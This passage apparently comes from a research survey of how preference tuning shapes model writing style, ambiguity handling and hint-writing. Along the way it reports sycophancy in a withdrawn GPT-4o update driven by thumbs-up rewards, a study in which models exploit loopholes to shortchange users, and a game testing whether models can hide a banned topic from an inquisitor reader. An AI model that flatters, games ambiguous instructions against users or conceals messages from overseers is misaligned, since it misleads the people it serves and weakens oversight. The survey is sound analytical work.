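A reward unaffected by goblins would score them higher in about half the datasets, so 76.2% suggests a real preference. It doesn't show how large the preference was, though a small one can be enough to produce the habit when the KL penalty is weak. The comparison also can't prove that the word itself raised the score, because an answer with a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could test the word separately from the playfulness by adding goblins to some answers and removing them from others, much as Bharadwaj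 and colleagues did with padding and lists.

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit had spread, it tracked creature mentions during training with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can also make it more likely in another.

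Later training could reinforce the habit. Developers often use a model's own answers as SFT examples, and some of the playful answers that had earned high rewards mentioned goblins. A model that imitates those answers learns to mention goblins even where doing so is not rewarded. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

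OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the creature mentions, and published a command for users who wanted the goblin mentions back.

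The OpenAI case ties a released model's habit to a training objective more firmly than any other, because OpenAI could inspect the scores, the prompts and the later training data. Hamilton and Mimno could count how often "Elias" appeared in OLMo's training stories but couldn't tell whether any reward had favoured the name. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's audit, though, and OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the decisive test.

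The goblins support the idea that optimisation can turn a bias in the scores into a habit, and they show that a reward for style can affect answers far outside its intended setting. They aren't evidence that raters reward clarity. OpenAI wanted playful language and got a figure of speech that the model overused. A narrow style needn't be plain, since a model can become more colourful and more repetitive at the same time.

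### Thumbs up

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is closer to ordinary preference tuning. Its rewards included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

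An invented example shows how a new signal can do this without any change to the old one. A user shares a shaky business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one:

| Reply | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The candid reply scores 0.2 higher than the flattering reply on the primary reward alone. With the thumbs reward added at equal weight, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, the optimal share of flattering replies rises from 12% to 88%. The two replies would tie if the thumbs reward had half that weight.

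Thumbs ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can enjoy praise for a business plan and regret following the plan a year later, but the rating records only the first reaction. OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured flattery, and some of its expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

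The earlier behaviour returned when OpenAI restored the previous version, which is good evidence that the update caused the flattery but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made it worse in some cases, but it doesn't report retraining the model with only the thumbs signal removed. The link to a training objective is therefore plausible but less specific than in the goblin case. The flattery case does involve real users' approval, as did the Llama 4 variant that Meta customised for Arena voters, whereas OpenAI doesn't say whether human judgements played any part in the Nerdy reward.

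A flattering tone can make a reply serve fewer purposes, even if it leaves the reply open to as many interpretations. A tactful response to a bad plan has to encourage the person and warn about the plan, and a model that has learned to seek approval may drop the warning.

Among other remedies, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities, reasoning that no single default could suit everyone. The options later included one called Nerdy.

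### "Limited bandwidth"

At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he answered, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. Wilkins's *Sam Altman Says Oops* cites a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who noticed a "flatter tone" and worse translation.

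The two models' launch announcements fit this account. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. When it launched GPT-5.2, it emphasised spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects, and mentioned writing only briefly.

Altman's answer is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities but weak evidence of how the prose got worse. Training on code and maths may have damaged it directly, for instance by making a dense technical style more likely everywhere, in which case OpenAI might need to change its reinforcement learning. Or OpenAI may have neglected prose by putting too little work into writing examples, skilled raters and tests of style, which more preference tuning with better judges of prose could fix. Altman's words suggest neglect. GPT-4.5 is also a different model, not an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.2, so the two could differ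 in many other ways.

Altman hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. The descriptions that OpenAI gives developers show a default style that keeps changing. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports these:

| Model | Default style, according to OpenAI's guides |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | generally more concise than GPT-5.5 |
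| GPT-6 Astra | detailed and formatted, with lists and tables that make answers easy to scan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | more concise and direct than earlier models |

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The default style went from detailed to terse in about two months, which doesn't look like the result of steady narrowing, though each default could be narrow in its own way.

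After a long task, GPT-6.2 Astra may show a new fault, leaving jargon and abbreviations from its reasoning in the final answer. OpenAI suggests telling it to write for someone who hasn't followed the work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers found its summaries needlessly hard to understand. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that some testers had missed substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, but accepted that the models' creative taste and ease of use still needed work.

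Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes user feedback as mostly negative. Mowshowitz thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is a reviewer's impression, and no test is offered that connects the prose to a grader. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better results with fewer output tokens. Pressure to save tokens might also encourage shorthand, though nobody has shown that it did.

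These complaints don't match the usual picture of a chatbot that spells everything out. An unexplained abbreviation makes the reader guess, but it has only one intended meaning. A model can therefore be hard to understand without being any better at deliberate ambiguity.

### Time is a river

OpenAI's accounts cover only its own models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined whether models from different companies give similar answers to requests that have no single right answer. They built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, mostly for some kind of creative writing. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each of the 25 answered 100 of the requests 50 times each, with settings that allowed considerable randomness.

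The researchers compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is one minus the semantic distance used for Olmo 3. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The average was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one. Both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

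The paper's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 25 models' 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map and saw two prominent regions, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the description of two clusters. They had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and record what it compared time to. They did this for answers from 43 models in the original project, all with publicly available weights, and for 750 new answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models:

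| Time is compared to | 43 models from the original project | 15 other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| a thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| a weaver or weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |

Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. In the second group, 132 answers offered several metaphors as options. Among the 617 with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The models therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, a pattern different from two clusters but hardly more varied.

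The topic Jiang and colleagues used, time, also favoured their argument. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, including love, food and the internet, responses about time were among the least varied.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection concerns the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, though they note that it isn't a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.71 between two companies' models could therefore come from answers that express different ideas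 about the same subject.

Some excess similarity remains, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But nobody knows how people would score on the same requests. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and perhaps most people would choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but decided against using them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

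Jiang and colleagues say that the causes of the similarity "remain unclear" and leave a full causal analysis to others. Among the possible causes, they list pretraining data, alignment and contamination from text written by other models. Such contamination could spread a habit between companies, much as OpenAI's reused answers passed the habit of mentioning goblins from one model to the next. The similarity could also come from pretraining, since every company's model will have been trained on text that describes time as a river.

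Jiang and colleagues tested one possible contributor to the shared phrasing. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from six reward models. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. This may be because reward models favor some answers arbitrarily over others that people like equally, a preference that training can turn into a fixed habit. But the match would probably be weaker for these answers anyway, because any scorer has smaller differences to track when the human ratings are close together. The researchers also didn't train a language model on these scores, so the experiment identifies a possible cause of the shared phrasing but doesn't show that it affected any company's model.

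### When models edit people's writing

A model's narrow style can also affect text that a person drafted. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, local news and abstracts of computer science papers. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. Its headline result, from a much smaller experiment within the study, is that rewriting by language models reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

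The researchers picked 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's launch. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro then rewrote them, following neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The complexity score averaged five features, four measuring variety of vocabulary and one measuring the distance between grammatically related words. If the score's variance fell, the texts had become more similar in complexity, but not necessarily simpler.

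The main results cover twelve combinations of two instructions, three models and two kinds of text. The variance fell by between 21% and about 50% in nine of them, fell by less in two, and rose in one. The rise, of about 23%, came when Llama corrected the grammar and syntax of abstracts, though it could be due to chance. The largest fall came when Llama rephrased Reddit stories, so even a small change in the instruction can have a large effect.

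All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones had replaced them by the time the journal published the study. The percentages describe those models' edits and may not hold for current models. OpenAI's default style has changed a lot since then, so the effect could now be larger or smaller.

The rewritten texts kept most of their content. In 87% of comparisons, the original and the rewrite had a similarity score above 0.95. Such a score would miss some losses of ambiguity, because removing a phrase's second meaning could leave the embedding of a whole story almost unchanged.

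The edits did remove traces of the author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict personal traits from people's original writing, then ran them on the rewritten versions. On speeches by members of the US Congress, the score for predicting the speaker's age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected by chance. After rewriting, the classifiers' errors also skewed towards labelling authors as older, male and Democratic.

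The researchers then looked for the same trend in published writing. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the variance of writing complexity declined in the stories, news and abstracts, though the decline in abstracts had begun earlier and became steeper after the launch. The researchers also used a detector to estimate how much of each month's text language models had written. Those estimates helped predict later changes in variance for stories and abstracts, but not for news. This is consistent with an effect of language models, though changes in who was posting, and about what, could also have contributed.

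Sourati and colleagues suggest that models favour common patterns because pretraining rewards the likeliest continuation, and that the tastes of a limited group of annotators narrow the output further. Their experiment can't test either explanation, because it compares people's writing with the edits of three finished assistants without including versions from before preference tuning.

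## How tuned models handle ambiguous requests

A user asks a chatbot, "Who played Annie?" The film has several versions, each with a different actress. To respond well, a model has to detect the ambiguity and then choose whether to ask which version the user means, name all the actresses, or pick one. It can detect the ambiguity and still pick one version without mentioning the others. Interpreting hints is a separate ability. Preference tuning could improve one of these abilities and damage another.

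### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how often models notice ambiguity with how often they ask about it. The study used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries that annotators had checked for multiple meanings. The sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. The ambiguous questions came with 2,460 rewrites, each specifying one meaning.

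Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba went through three settings. In the question-answering setting, they simply answered. In the judgement setting, they said whether each question was ambiguous. For the behavioural analysis, another model, GPT-5 nano, checked each reply for an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran the tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. These are the results for six of the models, without the passages except in the last column:

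| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked when given passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
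| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The other four models asked about at most 0.7% of the ambiguous questions. Almost every reply contained an answer, and refusals were very rare.

GPT-4o recognised four in five ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only one in 200. It also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, along with 65% of the rewrites, so its high recognition rate partly reflects a readiness to call questions ambiguous when someone raises the possibility. The difference between the first two columns is a better measure of how well a model notices ambiguity. It was about 24 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 for GPT-4o and less than 2 for Qwen2.5-14B. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

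The Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but made clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie suspect that models take supporting passages as a sign that a question is answerable. The passages also widened the difference between the first two columns for nine of the ten models, from 7 points to 25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most models thus got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones but, if anything, asked for clarification less often, which is good evidence that noticing ambiguity and asking about it are separate.

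The gap is probably smaller than the asking rates suggest. The prompt in the question-answering setting called for an answer, and the judge had no category for a reply that covered several readings. If a model had named the actress in each version of *Annie*, the judge would have recorded a plain answer, even though the reply handled the ambiguity well. None of the ten models is current, either. Su and Cardie argue that the cause is training that rewards replies for seeming helpful, but they tested only finished models, so they haven't shown this.

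### Raters who see only one reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, propose a more specific cause: raters usually judge only the next reply. A reply that guesses what the user meant and answers in full can look more helpful than a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better answer, because the benefit of asking appears only after the user responds.

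Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, make the same conjecture and put it in terms of what training maximises. Let θ be the user's goal, q the request, a₁ and a₂ the model's replies, o₁ the user's response to the first reply, and U the usefulness to the user. The two objectives are the averages of

- U(θ, q, a₁) in ordinary preference tuning
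- U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, …) over a whole conversation

A clarifying question may score poorly on the first objective and well on the second. Tests that give clarifying questions no credit also discourage models from asking them. Herlihy and colleagues add that a rater often can't tell what the original user wanted, and is less burdened than the user by a long answer that tries to cover every possibility.

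Vague requests are common. The team used a language model to classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it classified more than 23% as missing something essential to a good answer. One such request was "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why." GPT-4 usually answered these requests directly and sometimes hedged with a long list of possibilities, but it seldom asked a short clarifying question.

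In a simulated test of film recommendations, each simulated user had up to four requirements, such as a genre, but might reveal only some of them in the request. When the request revealed at most one, conversations that began with a few questions ended with better recommendations than those in which GPT-4 answered immediately. The questions were also much shorter than the direct answers, which GPT-4 padded with explanations and extra films. However, the test didn't account for real users who may lose patience and leave, because its simulated users always answered questions truthfully.

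Neither paper measured whether human raters mark down clarifying questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides some indirect evidence from UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people. Only 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The count included all questions, not just clarifying ones, and the rejected answers may have been worse in other ways.

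### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to continue the conversation before choosing the better reply. Suppose three people ask "Who played Annie?" and each has a different version in mind. A direct answer gives one of them the right name, so it scores 1/3. If the model instead asks which version they mean, each person replies and the model then answers. If two of them get the right name, the clarifying question scores 2/3 and becomes the preferred reply. A tie goes to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

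The researchers tested a version of this with simulated users on AmbigQA. They trained three small base models to ask clarifying questions by imitation, then applied DPO in two ways. One way ranked the questions with an ordinary reward model that had learned from judgements of single replies. The other ranked them by whether the simulated users eventually got the right answers. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers that it supplied:

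| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitation of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO on single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO on later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by later turns beat the ordinary reward model by about 4 to 6 points. This supports the claim that judging single replies is a poor way to identify useful questions. It doesn't test whether judging this way favours answers over questions, because both kinds of DPO compared one clarifying question with another. All the models in the last three rows asked a question every time.

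Some of the improvement may also come from hints in the simulated users' replies. These users knew the right answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, the rest could still narrow the possibilities. This would help explain why later-turn training also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.0 to 38.3.

Deciding when to ask was harder. Zhang and colleagues trained another version of each model that could either ask or answer. Llama 2 asked about 56% of the time, but its choices matched human labels of ambiguity in only 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly straight away, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choice. This may be the more useful skill, since asking doesn't help if the model can't use the reply.

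Other researchers score the questions a model asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, rewards a set of questions for being specific to the problem, answerable by the user, relevant to the task and not already covered by the request. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score a whole conversation. A model gets one point for identifying what the user meant, with deductions for every token it writes and for unhelpful or redundant questions. They found that models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in efficiency, so a model that asks more isn't necessarily better.

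*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that human builders in a block-building task usually acted on ambiguous instructions without asking for clarification, while language models sometimes asked first. Asking few questions is therefore a fault only if the answers would have been worth the interruption.

### Questions before and after preference tuning

Shaikh and colleagues also directly tested the effect of training. They used conversations in which one person gave another emotional support. At each of the supporter's turns, a model read the conversation so far and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then identified clarifying questions, follow-up questions and simple acknowledgements such as "I understand". Human supporters asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

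To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on example conversations (SFT) and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, saving ten checkpoints during each stage. They measured whether the model asked a question or gave an acknowledgement at the same points as the human supporter, correcting for chance agreement. SFT had no clear effect on agreement. During DPO, agreement fell as training continued. The correlation between agreement and training progress was −0.78 for clarifying questions, −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

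Clarifying questions didn't become rarer, though. They appeared in 0.47% of the SFT model's messages and 0.93% of the DPO model's, and both figures are so small that the difference could be due to chance. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. In this experiment, preference tuning seems to have affected when the model asked questions more than how often.

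The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 7B models that other developers had tuned on human preferences. On average across the three kinds of message, their frequency fell by 12.1% after DPO and 7.0% after RLHF, and agreement with the human supporters fell by about 40% in both cases. This is the most direct evidence that preference tuning makes models worse at checking what someone means, but the models are small and old, and one setting can't represent every kind of request. In Tülu 3, by contrast, DPO made the model more willing to hold back from answering most types of unanswerable question.

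### Exploiting a second reading

Models can also notice an ambiguity and use it against the user. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many gold rings as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some gold rings". A model could technically comply by handing over one ring, although the user almost certainly wanted more.

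When a user asked for "some" objects, Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials across a range of objects and prices, typically even when it had 10,000 to spare. In a separate multiple-choice test, it always took "some" to mean more than one, so it hadn't simply misunderstood the word. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but the Qwen models generally gave away more than one.

Another test used a rule whose meaning depends on how its parts are grouped. In one card game, a card earned 10 points if it "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model held a black, heart-shaped card with an H. This card earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if every 10-point card must be diamond-shaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described both readings and claimed the 90 points.

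A model that always grouped the words in the same way would sometimes pick the more profitable grouping by chance, so the researchers also swapped the payoffs. Always using one grouping would score 50 on average, and always choosing the more profitable one would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, but far below 100. A similar test with tax rules was harder to interpret because many models answered that the government would prefer the lower tax. Some answers included the argument that high rates would discourage economic activity, in which case a low bill would serve both sides.

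The conflicting goals came from the experimenters' instructions, not from the models. Giving away one ring can be seen as obeying the developer at the user's expense. Choi and colleagues also didn't compare the tuned models with base models, so the experiment doesn't show that preference tuning caused the behaviour. It does show that some tuned models can find a less obvious reading when given a reason to look for one. If such a model gives only one reading in an ordinary conversation, it may still be able to find the other.

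### Understanding what people imply

Tuning appears to have helped models understand hints. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges, such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" followed by "I wore gloves", which means no. For most models, an answer counted as correct if the model gave the text a higher probability with the right ending ("yes" or "no") than with the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

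| Type of model | No examples | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base models | 51–61% | 53–69% |
| Fine-tuned with one instruction for each dataset | 56–61% | 47–62% |
| Fine-tuned with a separate instruction for each example | 60–82% | 74–82% |

GPT-4 reached 86.5% when the prompt included worked reasoning. This helped with exchanges such as the question "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" and the reply "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus, but GPT-4 had previously taken it to mean no.

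The last row doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the companies behind those models published little about their training. Comparisons within one company's models are more informative. Cohere instruction-tuned its own base model to make the 52-billion-parameter Command model, and accuracy with five examples rose from 65.1% to 75.4%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which reportedly had SFT but no RLHF, scored 79.6%, while the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 scored 79.7%. SFT may therefore account for much of the improvement, and RLHF may do little harm.

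Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tracked how the ability to infer a speaker's intent changes during training. Their test pairs two replies that mean roughly the same thing but have different social effects. For example, a colleague asked "Are you going to the gym?" might reply, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what the speaker intended and why someone might choose one reply over the other. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations against references that GPT-4o had written and people had checked.

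Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored around 6 out of 10, while DPO models generally scored 8 or more. In six direct comparisons between an SFT model and its DPO successor, GPT-4.1 chose the DPO model's explanations 55% to 92% of the time. SFT usually helped too, although the largest OLMo-2 base model beat its SFT version. After DPO, more of the winning explanations dealt with social roles and politeness.

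These gains may partly reflect better explanations rather than better understanding, because the judge compared written answers. Human ratings of a sample broadly agreed with GPT-4.1's, but people may also favour a well-organised explanation. The yes-or-no test of Ruis and colleagues avoids that problem, and Yu and colleagues found that newer base models already did well on it. Three OLMo-2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5% without examples, compared with 57.7% for the much larger GPT-3. Much of the ability to understand hints can evidently come from pretraining, and these results give no evidence that preference tuning removes it.

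### A habit of answering

The evidence suggests that tuned models answer ambiguous requests more from learned habit than from a lost ability to recognise ambiguity. Models recognise at least some ambiguity when asked about it, and *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a few of a model's internal units carry information about whether a question is ambiguous. Their default behaviour is also fairly easy to change. When Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask about important details only if the user hadn't given them, it asked more when the request was vague and mostly answered directly when nothing was missing. Telling it only to consider whether it had enough information barely changed its behaviour.

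A few thousand training examples can also teach a model to ask for clarification. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that small Llama 2 and Mistral models never asked when given a plain question-answering prompt. An instruction about ambiguity made Llama 2 7B ask too often, and its score on the clear questions in one trivia set fell from 48 to 27. After training on 3,088 examples, half of them ambiguous, the model scored about 75 on the ambiguous trivia questions and around 60 on the clear ones.

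A model's judgement about when to ask may be harder to restore than its willingness to ask. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check its understanding, it asked follow-up questions about 50% more often than the human supporters did, and it asked its few clarifying questions at the wrong moments. No experiment here measures the ability to notice ambiguity in a base model and again after each training stage, so training could still have removed some of that ability.

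Newer models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three agents simulated office tasks with missing information and a tool for contacting the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In programming tasks, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested asked fewer questions than the task required. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions didn't address the details that mattered. Letting models reason before replying improved their code but didn't lead them to ask more.

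## Hints, subtext and messages with more than one aim

Writing a hint is a different skill from understanding one, because the writer has to predict who will understand it and who won't. Party games are a convenient test of this skill, since the other players' guesses determine whether a hint worked.

### Clues for some players and not others

Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, apply one general rule to several such games. A sender has a private meaning to convey and an intended audience, A, which contains at least one of the other players but not all of them. If S is the set of players who work out the meaning, the sender succeeds only if

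S = A

A clue fails if an intended reader misses it or if anyone else understands it. *Dixit* is less strict, because the storyteller scores three points whenever some but not all of the other players find the card, no matter which ones.

Seven language models played 100 rounds of a four-player card game, in a version with computer-generated pictures. In this game, a storyteller gives a clue to a card and the other three players try to find it. The researchers called a clue obvious if all three found the card, obscure if none did, and just right if one or two did. A perfect storyteller would have earned about 11 points per game from clues.

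| Model | Obvious | Obscure | Just right | Points from clues | Points from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 8% | 40% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 3% | 38% | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 2% | 26% | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 4% | 24% | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 3% | 23% | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 1% | 24% | 2.6 | 6.1 |
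| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 2% | 23% | 2.4 | 5.3 |

When the models failed, it was nearly always because their clues made the card too easy to find. Letting them remember earlier rounds made little difference. GPT-5 was the best guesser but only fifth at writing clues, so a model can score well overall despite being weak at writing them. *Can They Dixit?* (Balepur, Nguyen and Ki, 2025) found that five models ranked in the same order by *Dixit* score as on two general leaderboards. The small model GPT-4o mini outscored one of the three researchers over three games. But the human players' clues tended to be more abstract and to draw on outside knowledge, while the models' clues described the picture.

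A clue can be obvious without being literal. For a card showing a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 wrote "Too many heads of department", a pun that fits only one picture. The game tests whether some players identify the card from the clue and others don't, which is a stricter test than whether the wording has two meanings.

The audience in these games also consisted of language models. Models often make similar associations, so a clue that three of them understand might be clear to only one or two of three people. Ahuja and colleagues had no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

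### What two players both know

People often make private jokes that only some of their listeners will understand. To let models do the same, Ahuja and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same stories and told each copy which other player had them. The other two players, both Gemini 2.5 Flash, didn't have the stories. In one round, Gemini 2.5 Pro held a card with a turkey on it and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only its partner recognised the card.

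The shared stories reduced the proportion of obvious clues by 30% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their clues still scored only about half the maximum. Many of the failed clues referred to a story but also described the picture well enough for everyone to find it.

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the same stories, in some games without telling them that the other had them too:

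| Model | Told that the stories were shared | Clues that used a story | Points from clues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 83% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 93% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | no | 20% | 1.2 |

Each model could have worked out from the other's clues that both knew the same stories, but their written reasoning rarely included that conclusion. Gemini scored well anyway, apparently because it used the stories simply because they were in its prompt. An effective hint therefore doesn't prove that a model planned it for a particular reader.

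A second game, based on *Wavelength*, tests the rule more directly because the intended audience is fixed. The sender sees a scale, such as ephemeral to permanent, and a target position between 0 and 100, then gives a clue. Its team scores by guessing closer to the target than the opponents do. Each team has its own set of stories to draw on. The sender's team guessed closer in 29% to 37% of rounds, depending on the model. Two equally good guessers would each be closer slightly less than half the time because of ties, so these results show no sign that the clues favoured the sender's team. Most errors seemed to come from misjudging how a teammate would interpret the clue.

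### Stories with a censor among the readers

Writers under censorship have long used subtext to criticise a government without appearing to. Ahuja and colleagues based a test called *The Aesopian Author* on this practice. A model must write a story about a banned topic, such as democracy, so that a critic will recognise the topic but an inquisitor will take the story for something approved, such as praise of the monarch.

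Gemini 2.5 Pro played both readers. The critic could reread all the author's earlier stories, while the inquisitor had a profile of the author and a record of its own past verdicts. The author had ten attempts, but the game ended early if both readers detected the banned topic three times.

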